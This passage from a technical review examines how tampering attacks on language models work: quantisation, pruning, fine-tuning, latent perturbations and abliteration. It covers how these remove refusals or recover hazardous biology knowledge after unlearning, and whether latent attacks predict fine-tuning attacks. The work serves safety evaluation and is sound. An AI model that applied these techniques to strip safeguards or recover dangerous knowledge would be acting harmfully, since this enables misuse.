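Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, define the gap between neighbouring values as

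Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

where N is the number of bits and max|w| is the size of the largest weight in the block. In their illustration the largest weight is 200, so the gap is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. Developers usually unlearn with small updates in order to preserve utility, and a weight that has moved only slightly will often round to the same value as the original weight. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the same explanation. If the weights are spread evenly between the rounding boundaries, an update of 0.25 changes about 1% of the rounded weights at 4 bits and 16% at 8 bits. The 4-bit version of the unlearned model is then almost the 4-bit version of the original.

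Zhang and colleagues tested six unlearning methods on two 7-billion-parameter models, one trained on BBC news articles and the other on the Harry Potter books. With the four methods that included a constraint to protect utility, the models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after their weights were rounded to 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits changed little, and two 4-bit methods more sophisticated than simple rounding gave much the same results.

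Rounding the weights of one unlearned model raised its score for reproducing Harry Potter text from 13.0 to 75.6 out of 100, close to the original model's 85.3 after the same rounding. A control model that had never trained on the books went from 14.3 to 13.6. Rounding adds no new text, so the knowledge was almost certainly still in the unlearned model's weights.

The results for RMU are harder to interpret. Rounding raised the score for reproducing the text from 14.2 to 50.5 for the RMU model, and from 11.7 to 43.0 for a version combined with latent adversarial training. But before rounding, both models scored zero on related questions they should have been able to answer, and after rounding they scored 41.8 and 37.9. Unlearning had evidently damaged these models badly, and rounding undid the damage along with the forgetting. The result may not carry over to an RMU model that works normally.

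Developers of newer methods test them against rounding. *KUDA* (2026) reports that its unlearning holds at both 8 and 4 bits, including for the hazardous knowledge in WMDP. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) also describes its method as robust to 4-bit rounding, although the model's score for knowledge of news articles it was meant to forget rose 9.4 points to 28.8.

However, a developer can make the weight changes large enough to survive rounding, and so pass this test without removing the knowledge. Zhang and colleagues did roughly this when they raised the learning rate and updated only the parts of the model most relevant to the forgotten text. With one method, the score for reproducing Harry Potter then stayed almost constant, at 16.6 before rounding and 16.4 after. That result doesn't show whether fine-tuning would recover the text. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*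 (2025) describes an unlearned Yi-6B model that recovered the forgotten material through further training but not through quantisation, so it would pass this test even though the material had not been removed.

Pruning takes just as little compute, but its effect depends heavily on which weights the evaluator removes. Chen and colleagues set 3% of the feed-forward weights of Llama-3.2-1B to zero. Removing the largest weights reduced the model's utility score to 0, compared with 0.59 for a model that had never seen the material to be forgotten. Removing weights that mattered more for that material than for other material left utility at 0.41. Chen and colleagues used pruning to make a model forget, whereas Che and colleagues included it among the attacks they compared with fine-tuning.

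### Distance from the original weights

If rounding the weights recovers knowledge because unlearning barely moved them, then the distance they moved might predict how easily fine-tuning brings the knowledge back. Anyone with the original and unlearned weights can calculate this distance, ‖θ_unlearned − θ_original‖, without running an attack.

The best evidence for the idea comes from image classifiers. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to recognise objects, then used about a dozen methods to make them forget particular training images. They chose atypical images, such as unusual pictures of aeroplanes, because a network can classify typical ones correctly without having seen them. After unlearning, accuracy on the forgotten images was around 50%. With several methods, fine-tuning on only the remaining images brought it back to nearly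 100%. A network trained from scratch without the forgotten images stayed at about 50%, so the networks that recovered must have kept some trace of those images.

Methods that moved the weights further generally resisted this relearning better. Siddiqui and colleagues compared the methods on a chart without giving a correlation coefficient, but they also tested the idea by deliberately moving the weights. Training a network to move away from its original weights made it much more resistant, as did adding random noise and then repairing the network on the remaining images. Both approaches were among the most resistant, but the most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new images.

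They also examined linear connectivity. For this test, an evaluator builds a series of networks with weights

(1 − t) × θ_original + t × θ_unlearned

for t between 0 and 1, and measures the accuracy of each. If accuracy stays high along the whole line, the two networks are linearly connected. If it collapses in between, there is a barrier. The network trained from scratch had a barrier between it and the original, and so did networks from some of the more resistant unlearning methods. SCRUB, a method that relearning defeated easily, had none. But when Siddiqui and colleagues trained networks specifically to create a barrier, the barrier was large and the resistance was weaker than that of the networks they had pushed further away. They concluded that distance was the more reliable predictor.

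Image classifiers and language models differed under quantisation. The classifiers' accuracy on forgotten images did not recover at any precision, and at about 8 bits the networks stopped working. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that language models are more vulnerable because they have many more weights, each of which moves less during unlearning. The classifiers are another case of models that passed a quantisation test but failed under fine-tuning.

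Distance predicts relearning much less well in language models. Chen and colleagues compared 30 Llama models, with 1 or 3 billion parameters, that had unlearned facts about fictitious authors, leaving out any whose utility had collapsed. They fine-tuned each on a mixture of forgotten and retained material. The rank correlation between distance and the amount of knowledge recovered was −0.36, where −1 would mean that models that had moved further always recovered less. Without the models made by their own pruning method, the correlation was −0.10, and for the 3-billion-parameter models alone it was slightly positive.

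The distance a model's weights have moved can be a misleading measure of robustness. The noisy 14-billion-parameter model had forgotten almost nothing, so fine-tuning had nothing to recover and did not raise its accuracy. Its weights had also moved almost as far as those of a model that Chen and colleagues had unlearned by pruning. The noisy model therefore looked robust by both measures.

Chen and colleagues propose a score called FRAG that takes account of which weights moved. A small sample of text shows how active each input to a layer is on the material to be forgotten and on the material to be retained. For the weight Wᵢⱼ, which connects input j to output i, they calculate

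Fᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| × (activity of j on forgotten text / activity of j on retained text)

and a matching Rᵢⱼ with the ratio turned upside down. If D holds the squared change in every weight, then

FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

A high score means that unlearning changed mostly the weights that matter for the forgotten material. This should help against fine-tuning on harmless text, because the gradient for a weight is proportional to the activity of its input. Weights whose inputs are barely active on harmless text hardly change during such training, so the changes that unlearning made to them survive. The argument is weaker when an attacker trains on the forgotten material itself, which makes those inputs active again.

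Even under the mixed attack, FRAG had a rank correlation of −0.78 with recovery, or −0.74 when Chen and colleagues excluded their own method. It took 25 seconds to calculate for a 1-billion-parameter model, compared with about 30 minutes for the shortest fine-tuning attack. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FRAG mainly separates methods that change a few selected weights from methods that change many weights slightly. It may not help compare methods within the second group. Their averages for three common methods of that kind are in the wrong order at both model sizes, and RMU has both the highest FRAG score of the three and the largest recovery.

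Direct evidence on curvature is scarcer. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) tries to slow relearning by repeatedly blending a model's weights with random ones to raise their condition number, which is typically high in untrained networks and tends to fall during training. Even if this slows relearning, it would not show whether curvature can rank models unlearned by other methods.

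*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found the opposite correlation to the one the distance hypothesis predicts. It scored how much unlearning had changed the internal structure of 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B, then fine-tuned each to recover hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge. Models with larger changes recovered more, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Two of the most changed, RMU and a variant of it, regained 27 and 30 percentage points. But unlearning had done almost nothing to some of the 11, so they had both small changes and little to recover, which inflates the correlation.

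## How activation changes and weight changes are related

A latent attack changes activations and fine-tuning changes weights, but weights affect a model's output only through the activations they help compute. Any weight update is therefore equivalent to a set of activation shifts, one for each token the model processes. A latent test that covered all of those shifts would also cover the update, but real latent tests cover only some of them.

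### From a safe shift to a safe update

Suppose a layer multiplies an activation h by a weight matrix W, and fine-tuning changes the matrix to W + ΔW. The output becomes

(W + ΔW)h = Wh + ΔW h

This is the same output the layer would give if W stayed as it was and someone added the vector ΔW h afterwards. The length of that vector has a limit:

‖ΔW h‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ × ‖h‖

Here ‖ΔW‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which ΔW stretches any vector.

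Now suppose the model stays safe whatever vectors of length ε or less anyone adds at this point, even with a different vector for every token. Let H be the length of the longest activation that ever enters the matrix. An update with

‖ΔW‖ ≤ ε / H

can't shift any token by more than ε, so the model stays safe under every such update. If ε is 0.5 and H is 5, this covers all changes to W with a spectral norm of up to 0.1, whatever data produced them and however many training steps they took. In principle, then, a fact about activations can rule out a whole class of fine-tuning attacks that nobody has run.

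The conditions are very hard to meet in practice. The bound covers one matrix, but fine-tuning usually changes matrices in many layers at once. Small shifts in different layers can add up. For example, if refusals fail once some internal score falls by 10, and a permitted shift in any single layer lowers it by 1, the model would pass a test of each layer separately. But shifts in 20 layers together could lower the score by about 20. To extend the bound, an evaluator would have to show that the model stays safe under simultaneous shifts in every layer that fine-tuning might change. H for each layer would also have to allow for the longer activations that earlier shifts might cause.

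The bound also requires safety under *every* shift up to ε, while a latent attack only searches for a harmful one and may miss it. Che and colleagues make a similar point about prompts, where the failures an evaluator finds set only a lower bound on the worst case. A universal attack covers even less because it uses a single shift. The bound is a reason to expect latent and fine-tuning results to be related, but no latent attack described so far comes close to certifying a model with it.

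### A worked example with two inputs

Take an activation h = (3, 4), which has length 5, and the weight change

ΔW = 0.1 · u · vᵀ, with u = (0, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8)

This matrix takes the component of its input along v, multiplies it by 0.1 and outputs the result along u. For h, the component is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, so the shift is (0, 0.5). The spectral norm of ΔW is 0.1, so this is the longest shift the bound allows.

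A second activation, h′ = (4, −3), has the same length as h but is perpendicular to it. Its measurement is 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0, so the weight change doesn't move it. If h came from harmful requests and h′ from ordinary ones, the update could change the model's response to the harmful requests without affecting its response to the ordinary ones. Adding the same shift of (0, 0.5) to every activation would move both h and h′.

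However, a weight change can reproduce the universal shift. Replacing ΔW with 0.02 · u · (7, 1) moves both h and h′ by exactly (0, 0.5), with a slightly larger spectral norm of about 0.14. In a real model, this works to the extent that the activations share a component the matrix can act on. A universal shift can't reproduce the original ΔW, because no single vector can move h and leave h′ where it is.

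A latent attack that chooses a separate shift for each token can be selective too. For one token it is interchangeable with a weight change, as Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, showed while studying how examples in a prompt affect a model. They proved that the smallest weight change that shifts the output for h by a chosen vector δ is

ΔW = δ hᵀ / ‖h‖²

and that it leaves inputs at right angles to h unchanged. With h = (3, 4) and δ = (0, 0.5), the formula gives exactly the matrix in the example. When they replaced a prompt's examples with weight and bias changes of this kind in a small 10-layer transformer, the layers' outputs matched to about one part in a million.

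The equivalence doesn't hold exactly over a whole text, because the same matrix applies to every token. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the formula to all positions in a text and gets a different weight change for each. Dherin and colleagues concluded that one fixed update can't in general reproduce all these changes exactly. They could approximate the changes by fitting one update to many inputs at once, and the approximation was more accurate on new inputs when they fitted more inputs. They tested this only on a one-layer model trained on simple regression problems.

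The difficulty is greatest when two activations are nearly the same. Suppose an attack shifts h = (3, 4) by (0, 0.5) and (3.1, 4) by (0, −0.5). The activations are 0.1 apart and their shifts differ by a vector of length 1, so a matrix that produced both shifts would need a spectral norm of at least 10. That is 100 times the norm in the original example, although neither activation moves further than it did there.

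### Why the two kinds of attack might agree

Attacks on weights and attacks on activations should agree most closely when a safeguard depends on a few directions in activation space. Abliteration, a weight edit that removes refusals, is a clear example. If r is a unit vector along the direction that represents refusal, the edit replaces a weight matrix W with W − r rᵀW. This removes the component along r from the matrix's output for each token, which is the same result an attacker would get by deleting that component from the activations.

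Other attacks may act on the same direction. *ASGuard* (2025) describes an earlier defence, ReFAT, which draws on the finding that many different jailbreaks suppress a single refusal feature. ReFAT trains models to refuse even without that feature. If fine-tuning attacks also work mainly by suppressing this feature, a model that resists a latent attack on refusal should tend to resist fine-tuning as well. But the single-feature premise may be too simple, since more recent work has found several independent refusal directions.

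There is also evidence that changes to activations can do most of what fine-tuning does. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) trained small adapters that adjust the activations after every layer and leave the weights unchanged. On six ordinary benchmarks of reasoning, arithmetic and similar skills, the adapted models came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning on average. These adapters compute a different shift for each activation, so they are much more flexible than a universal attack. But they also tried one fixed vector per layer, which came within 1.7 to 4.7 points of full fine-tuning, depending on the model. For tasks like these, a fixed shift at each layer seems to produce most of the effect of fine-tuning.

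Their analysis is also relevant to where an evaluator should perturb a model. In each layer of a modern language model, an attention step moves information between tokens, then a feed-forward step processes each token separately. An activation shift before the feed-forward step can imitate many small changes to that step's weights, but not changes to its last matrix, which writes the step's output. A shift just after the step can account for those, but it misses changes that bypass the feed-forward step on their way to the next layer. In one Llama model, the feed-forward output vector was only 40% to 70% as long as the vector for the layer's whole output. Perturbing the whole output can therefore stand in for more kinds of weight change than perturbing a point inside the layer.

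When Adila and colleagues trained weights and activation adapters together on the same task, both learned largely the same directions, and the researchers had to make them learn different ones to get much benefit from combining them. This is encouraging for the proxy because it suggests that gradient-based searches in the two spaces find similar solutions when they have the same goal and data. The comparison is limited, however, because the mathematics holds for small changes and the tasks did not involve overcoming a safeguard.

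### Why they might disagree

Fine-tuning can teach a model things it doesn't know, so it can succeed even when unlearning has deleted the knowledge and a latent attack has nothing left to elicit. Fine-tuning also has far more values to adjust. In a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, a perturbation at one layer has 4,096 adjustable values per token position. A rank-16 LoRA update to one 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has about 131,000, and a typical run trains many such updates.

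Fine-tuning is also selective, as the worked example showed, whereas a fixed vector treats all inputs alike. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, give some idea of how much a fixed vector loses as a result. They trained LoRA adapters to make models answer in three harmless styles: elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language. They then worked out how each adapter shifts the activations at one layer, averaged that shift over many prompts, and added the average to the original model's activations in place of the adapter. This conversion introduces two errors. It treats the adapter's effect as proportional to the size of the weight change, which is accurate only for small changes, and it ignores differences between prompts.

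Across three models and all combinations of the styles, the adapters produced the intended style 78.2% of the time and the fixed vectors 42.6%. The gap was wider for analogies (74.2% and 20.2%) than for bullet points (94.3% and 63.5%), which makes sense if bullet points need roughly the same shift for every question, while a good analogy depends on the question's subject. The comparison isn't a clean measure of selectivity, because the adapters acted at every layer and the vectors at only one. The fixed vectors of Adila and colleagues, trained directly and applied at every layer, did much better relative to fine-tuning, so using a single layer probably accounts for some of the gap.

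Another source of disagreement is how far training moves the weights. The bound depends only on where training ends, which can be outside the region it covers. If each step changes W by 0.001 in spectral norm, 100 steps in a consistent direction reach a limit of 0.1, and an attacker can keep training past it. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) raises the same objection to defences such as Vaccine, which trains a model to keep refusing while its activations are under attack, in the hope that it will then withstand fine-tuning. This training protects the model against perturbations of a limited size, but a later attacker can exceed that limit.

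Many small steps can also end somewhere that the first step gave no hint of. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, analysed the path of fine-tuning on harmless data. If g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and ∇g is the matrix that describes how the gradient changes from place to place, the weights after a short training time t have moved by approximately

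−t g + ½ t² (∇g) g

The first term gives the path's initial direction, and the second describes how the path bends. Even if g is almost perpendicular to the few weight directions that safety depends on, the second term may point along them. Movement in those directions then grows with t². The damage grows with the square of the movement, so it grows at least as fast as t⁴, and at that rate doubling the training time would multiply it by 16.

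Springer and colleagues call this collapse inevitable under certain conditions, which they checked only in part. They confirmed that safety-related curvature is concentrated in few directions, but didn't measure how strongly the path bends towards those directions in a real model because that would have taken too much compute. Instead, they fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and scored how much the total weight change overlapped with the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, the score mostly separated the datasets that made the models harmful from those that didn't. With LoRA, there was no clear relationship. Computing the score requires the fine-tuned weights, so it can't replace running the attack. Their argument is a plausible reason to distrust any test that covers only the first few steps of fine-tuning, but it doesn't yet explain how real attacks unfold.

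All of these differences favour fine-tuning, but latent attacks can put a model into states that no modest weight update would produce. An attack with a separate shift for each token can push near-identical activations in opposite directions, as in the example that needed a spectral norm of 10. Fort's experiments, in which perturbed activations forced a model to output specific strings of random tokens, are probably an extreme case. A model could therefore fail a latent test even though no fine-tuning attack of comparable size would break it. Universal attacks are less prone to such false alarms because they can't tailor the shift to each prompt, but for the same reason they can't reproduce the selectivity of fine-tuning.

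### Do different attacks break a model in the same way?

Researchers have found that attacks on a safeguard can damage different internal mechanisms, even when the attacks are all forms of fine-tuning. One attack is therefore not necessarily a reasonable proxy for another. Most of these comparisons used refusal-trained models.

In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat in two ways, each with only ten training examples. One attack used harmful requests with compliant answers. The other used no harmful requests and trained the model to adopt a new identity and begin its answers by introducing itself. Both attacks raised the average harmfulness of the model's responses from nearly 1 to about 4.5 on a five-point scale.

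They then used probes to test whether the model's activations still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. In the original model, the distinction was clear from about the 14th of its 32 layers onwards. After training on harmful examples, it was still clear in the middle layers but faded sharply after the 19th. After the identity attack, it remained almost as clear as in the original model, but it no longer led the model to refuse harmful requests.

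Training on harmful examples also moved the activations for harmful requests much further than those for harmless ones, whereas the identity attack moved both by about the same distance. A universal latent attack looks more like the identity attack in this respect, so it might predict that attack better than it predicts training on harmful examples. However, equal distances don't prove that the activations moved in the same direction, and Leong and colleagues didn't run any latent attacks on the models.

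In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) compared a wider range of methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned each model on harmful answers, trained it by reinforcement learning with a judge model that rewarded harmful responses, or removed its refusal direction by abliteration. All three methods brought harmful compliance close to the maximum. When asked to assess a harmful request instead of answering it, the models trained by reinforcement learning were still about as reliable as the originals at recognising that it broke the rules. The fine-tuned models mostly failed to recognise this.

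Kabir and Tiganj also tried to repair the damage by restoring the original refusal direction in the activations. This brought back much of the refusal behaviour after abliteration, some after reinforcement learning and essentially none after fine-tuning. Abliteration is the method most like an activation change, so a latent attack that mainly suppresses the refusal direction may predict the effects of abliteration well but miss whatever else fine-tuning does.

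However, Kabir and Tiganj's fine-tuning attack was unusually destructive. It reduced the Llama model's score on a set of school-level maths problems from 76.9% to 2.4%, which would exceed any reasonable limit on lost utility. They acknowledge that the learning rates and numbers of updates differed across methods, and that they didn't repeat the runs with different random seeds. Overtraining may therefore have caused some of the widespread internal change.

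One of their tests also gave more mixed results than their summary suggests. They asked the attacked models to reflect on safety before answering. This cut the harmfulness score from 5.0 to 1.0 for the Qwen model attacked with reinforcement learning, but only from 4.8 to 4.1 for the one attacked with fine-tuning. For Llama, the scores fell by about the same amount, from 5.0 to 2.7 with reinforcement learning and from 4.9 to 2.5 with fine-tuning.

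Even if two attacks work in different ways, one can still usefully rank models by their vulnerability to the other, provided that a defence that blocks one usually blocks the other. Both studies started from models without special defences against tampering, so their results don't show whether this happens. A comparison by Che and colleagues across their unlearned models is less reassuring, because adversarial fine-tuning had a different pattern of successes from all the other attacks, including the latent ones.

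Weight changes and activation changes can also reinforce each other. *Steering Awareness* (2025) used LoRA to train Qwen 2.5 32B to detect when someone was altering its activations, a task with no harmful purpose. The original model complied with 1% of 100 harmful requests, or 13% when a strong vector promoting harmful compliance was added to its activations. After the LoRA training, it complied with 23% without the vector and 49% with it. Together, the two changes added 48 percentage points, more than the sum of their separate effects (12 for the vector and 22 for the training). These figures come from one model and a judge that matches text patterns, but they suggest that a latent test of the released weights may be a poor guide to how a later fine-tuned version would respond to the same perturbation.

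## Knowledge-removal safeguards: do latent attacks and fine-tuning agree?

If latent attacks are a good proxy for fine-tuning, unlearned models that resist one should tend to resist the other. Che and colleagues ran both on the same 65 models, which is the closest to a direct test of this, and their results give the proxy little support. Adversarial fine-tuning restored most of the lost knowledge under seven of eight unlearning methods, and its pattern of successes differed from that of every other attack. *Deep Ignorance*, the study of models trained on filtered data, shows a sharper disagreement, with the same two defences ranking in opposite orders under a latent test and a fine-tuning test.

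### Eight unlearning methods and 11 attacks

Each unlearning method used 1,600 hazardous biology passages as the material to forget and up to 1,600 Wikipedia passages to preserve the model's other abilities. Che and colleagues took eight evenly spaced checkpoints from each method and chose training settings that made the unlearning gradual, so some models barely differed from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and others scored close to chance on hazardous biology. The 65th model was a TAR model that its developers had already released.

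Che and colleagues attacked every model in 11 ways. Five were prompt attacks. Two of these used gradients to pick adversarial tokens, one searched for text to which the model assigns high probability, one had another language model write and revise the attack, and one used a single handwritten passage. The other six were tampering attacks, which consisted of perturbing the embeddings, perturbing layer 5, pruning 15% of the weights, fine-tuning on Wikipedia with LoRA, adversarial fine-tuning with LoRA, and adversarial fine-tuning of all the weights. Adversarial fine-tuning here includes training on harmless biology papers as well as hazardous ones.

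The table shows the checkpoint with the highest unlearning score for each method. Accuracies are percentages on WMDP-Bio, where the original model scores 70. The last column shows the share of the lost accuracy that the most effective tampering attack restored.

| Method | How it works | Unlearning score | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Share regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
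| GradDiff | Raises the training loss on hazardous text and keeps it low on other text | 0.17 | 25 | 27 | 67 | 93% |
| RMU | Pushes activations for hazardous text in a random direction | 0.84 | 26 | 34 | 57 | 70% |
| RMU + LAT | Adds latent adversarial training to RMU | 0.73 | 32 | 39 | 64 | 84% |
| RepNoise | Makes activations for hazardous text resemble random noise | 0.78 | 29 | 30 | 65 | 88% |
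| ELM | Trains the model to imitate one that lacks the knowledge | 0.95 | 24 | 38 | 71 | 102% |
| Circuit breaking | Makes activations for hazardous text perpendicular to the original ones | 0.96 | 26 | 28 | 66 | 91% |
| TAR | Trains the model against simulated fine-tuning | 0.09 | 28 | 29 | 36 | 19% |
| PB&J | Removes activation directions that matter for hazardous text | 0.85 | 31 | 32 | 64 | 85% |

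Prompt attacks recovered at most 14 points. Tampering recovered at least 31 points from every method except TAR, whose model could barely write fluent text. Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning alone regained more than 30 points from every method that preserved utility, so it accounts for these recoveries. ELM's share exceeds 100% because its model ended at 71%, the same score the original model reached under its own most effective tampering attack.

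The unlearning score doesn't account for attacks, so it is a poor guide to how well unlearning withstands them. The circuit-breaking model has the highest score, yet under attack it regained 91% of the knowledge it had lost, compared with 70% for the lower-scoring RMU model.

### How little training it took

A single full fine-tuning step on 64 passages of harmless biology raised WMDP-Bio accuracy by more than 25 points on six of the eight methods. One step on at most about 33,000 tokens is very unlikely to have taught the model hundreds of specialised facts, so the knowledge must have been mostly intact in the weights.

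Some of the gain might come from test-taking shortcuts, because Che and colleagues used the full set of questions, including those that can be answered with shortcuts. But seven of the eight methods ended between 57% and 71%, well above the 46% a model can get by always choosing the longest option.

The paper's best-known claim is that fine-tuning undoes unlearning within 16 steps. Its main text puts every fine-tuning attack within 16 steps and 128 examples, but the appendix lists four of the nine configurations with 400 examples and 25 or 50 steps. (For the one with 25 steps, the listed batch size and number of passes through the data imply 50.) The results for TAR also differ slightly between the text, where one attack raises its accuracy by over 10 points, and the table of best checkpoints, which shows a rise of 8. These discrepancies don't affect the one-step result, which is enough to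 show that the unlearning methods are vulnerable to fine-tuning. But an evaluator shouldn't quote "16 steps" as the number needed for every recovery in the table.

### Adding latent adversarial training to RMU

If resistance to latent perturbations carried over to fine-tuning, adding LAT to RMU should have made it harder to restore the removed knowledge by fine-tuning. Comparing RMU with and without LAT is a fairly clean test, because both methods changed the same three layers and shared all the settings that Che and colleagues list for both.

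LAT brought no visible benefit. The most effective tampering attack gained 31 points without LAT and 32 with it. But the LAT version had less of its hazardous knowledge removed before the attack, so it regained a larger share of what it had lost and ended with more hazardous knowledge.

The comparison involves only one training run of each method, and a 7-point difference between single runs could easily be chance, so it does not establish that LAT makes unlearning weaker. LAT also may not have worked as intended here, since the best prompt attack gained about as much with it (7 points) as without it (8). In other experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues found that LAT modestly improved resistance to tampering. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that training against perturbed activations reliably protects against changed weights.

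### Which attacks succeed on the same models

Che and colleagues recorded the gain from each attack on each of the 65 models and calculated the correlation between every pair of attacks. Prompt attacks correlated strongly with one another, from 0.78 to 0.97. Correlations involving tampering attacks, including those between two tampering attacks, varied more and were generally weaker. These include the two correlations that matter for the proxy, latent with LoRA and latent with full fine-tuning.

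They also ran a principal component analysis, which looks for a few patterns that account for most of the variation in a table of numbers. Each row of the table held one model's 11 gains. They centred the data and multiplied each row by the square root of that model's unlearning score. Because the analysis works with squared values, this made each model's influence proportional to its score.

Three components explained 89% of the variation, which Che and colleagues take as a sign that the attacks exploit related mechanisms. This doesn't establish that latent attacks are a good proxy for fine-tuning, because three components could explain 89% even if fine-tuning had its own component and no relation to latent attacks. Five of the 11 attacks were prompt attacks that nearly duplicated one another, so a single component could cover most of what they had in common, leaving two components for the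 other six attacks.

The first component points to such a separation, with the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks apart from all the others. Part of that separation may reflect the size of the gains, which were much larger for fine-tuning than for prompt attacks. Unless an analyst rescales the columns, the first component will tend to follow the attacks whose gains vary most.

Clustering the attacks by correlation, which ignores the size of the gains, gave a similar result. Attacks mostly grouped by type of algorithm. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia and pruning grouped with the gradient-free prompt attacks, so different forms of fine-tuning did not always match closely. The two adversarial fine-tuning attacks also differed considerably from each other. If LoRA on biology papers predicts full fine-tuning on biology papers only moderately well, a latent attack that perturbs layer 5 is unlikely to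 predict it better.

The weighting makes it harder to tell from these data whether latent attacks and fine-tuning agree. TAR was the only method that resisted fine-tuning, but its best checkpoint, with a score of 0.09, has less than a tenth of the influence of the best circuit-breaking checkpoint. Giving TAR so little weight is defensible, because nobody would want to release a model that can't write fluently. But the other methods all regained between 70% and 102% of what they had lost, which leaves little variation in fine-tuning resistance to correlate with the latent-attack results.

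Che and colleagues also tested whether a simple internal measurement could predict robustness. They compared the rank of the activations (roughly, how many independent directions they occupy) on hazardous text before and after unlearning. Contrary to their expectation, the difference did not track robustness.

### The headline correlations are about prompts

The study is often relevant to discussions of latent proxies because it reports that latent and embedding attacks correlate with prompt attacks, which stood in for jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet. That doesn't establish a correlation between latent attacks and fine-tuning.

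Correlation does not pass along a chain in the way one might expect. Write r₁ for the correlation between latent and prompt attacks, and r₂ for the correlation between prompt attacks and fine-tuning. The correlation between latent attacks and fine-tuning can then lie anywhere in the range

r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

If r₁ were 0.8 and r₂ were 0.3, the range would run from −0.33 to 0.81. Latent attacks could therefore predict the results of fine-tuning attacks very well, or models that resisted latent attacks could be slightly more vulnerable to fine-tuning than the rest.

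A value of 0.3 for r₂ is plausible. Across the eight methods in the table, the rank correlation between the gain from the best prompt attack and the gain from the best tampering attack is about 0.3. It falls to about 0.06 without GradDiff and TAR, the two methods that ruined the model's fluency. RMU was among the methods most vulnerable to prompt attacks, yet the best tampering attack gained less against it than against any other method that kept the model usable. These correlations are rough because the methods are few and the figures coarse, but they are enough to show that an evaluator can infer very little about resistance to fine-tuning from good results against prompt attacks.

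Even the link between latent attacks and prompts weakened under a harder test, a proprietary prompt attack contributed by the UK AI Security Institute. Only pruning and fine-tuning on Wikipedia still correlated clearly with it. The institute also supplied its own test of dangerous biology knowledge, which correlated at 0.64 with ordinary accuracy on WMDP-Bio. After Che and colleagues controlled for ordinary accuracy, most tampering results on WMDP-Bio added little information about how a model would do on the institute's test. A proxy may therefore predict the results of a new attack on the same questions but not results on different questions, which is a separate problem for anyone more concerned with real misuse than with WMDP-Bio.

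One part of the study could serve as a model for testing the proxy properly. Che and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted the result of the most successful prompt attack on a model from the results of a few other attacks. They fitted it on models from all but one unlearning method, tested it on models from the remaining method, and repeated this for each method. This imitates the position of an evaluator who receives a model with an unfamiliar defence. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 without tampering attacks and 0.83 when they were included.

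The same procedure, with latent attacks as predictors and fine-tuning as the target, would show how well latent attacks predict the results of fine-tuning. Their predictions would have to be more accurate than those based on the model's starting accuracy alone. Che and colleagues have released 64 of their models, so other researchers could run this test without training new ones.

### Sixty-five models, but only eight methods

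Eight checkpoints from one training run are closely related, so Che and colleagues do not treat their p values as formal tests. With 65 independent models, a rank correlation above about 0.24 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. With eight independent methods, the threshold is about 0.74. The right threshold is between the two and probably nearer 0.74, because an evaluator wants to know how the proxy behaves on a new method.

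Checkpoints can also create a correlation that is useless in practice. Suppose that, whatever the unlearning method, a latent attack always recovers 20% of the lost knowledge and fine-tuning always recovers 80%. As unlearning takes a model from 70% accuracy down to 30%, the latent gain rises from 0 to 8 points and the fine-tuning gain from 0 to 32. The two gains correlate perfectly across the checkpoints. But the latent attack would give the same result for any two models that start at 30%, so it couldn't help choose between them. Weighting by the unlearning score reduces this problem, because early checkpoints count for less, but can't remove it. Comparing models from different methods at similar starting accuracies would be better.

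All 65 models are also derived from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Che and colleagues note that other models may behave differently. Results from one base model can't show whether the distance between fine-tuning and the other attacks depends on the model's size or on how its developers trained it.

### Models that never learned the material

Nobody knows in advance how much knowledge unlearning leaves in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this problem by building models that had hardly seen the material. They trained each model from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with or without filtering the material out of the data.

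Their filter flagged any document containing at least two keywords from a list. The stronger version discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of documents from the main phase of training and 9.4% from a shorter final phase. The weaker version did the same in the main phase, but in the final phase it discarded only the flagged documents that a trained classifier classified as dangerous, about 5% of the total. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge and reasoning.

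For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, with and without LAT. They overstated Che and colleagues' results when they justified this choice by saying that circuit breaking had been found the best method for resisting tampering. It had the best unlearning score, but models treated with RMU and several other methods regained less knowledge under attack. Filtering therefore beat a strong and popular defence, though perhaps not the most tamper-resistant one available.

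They then tested every model with fine-tuning and with universal latent attacks, which they optimised on 32 questions and repeated three times. Adversarial fine-tuning made two passes through the 24,453 hazardous-biology documents that accompany WMDP, or 305 million tokens over as many as 10,000 steps. Benign fine-tuning used Wikipedia text in the same way. The results compare as follows:

| Test | Filtered models | Circuit breaking on the unfiltered model |
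|---|---|---|
| Latent attack, multiple-choice questions | Surprisingly vulnerable | With LAT, more resistant than filtering |
| Latent attack, cloze questions | More resistant than circuit breaking | Less resistant than filtering |
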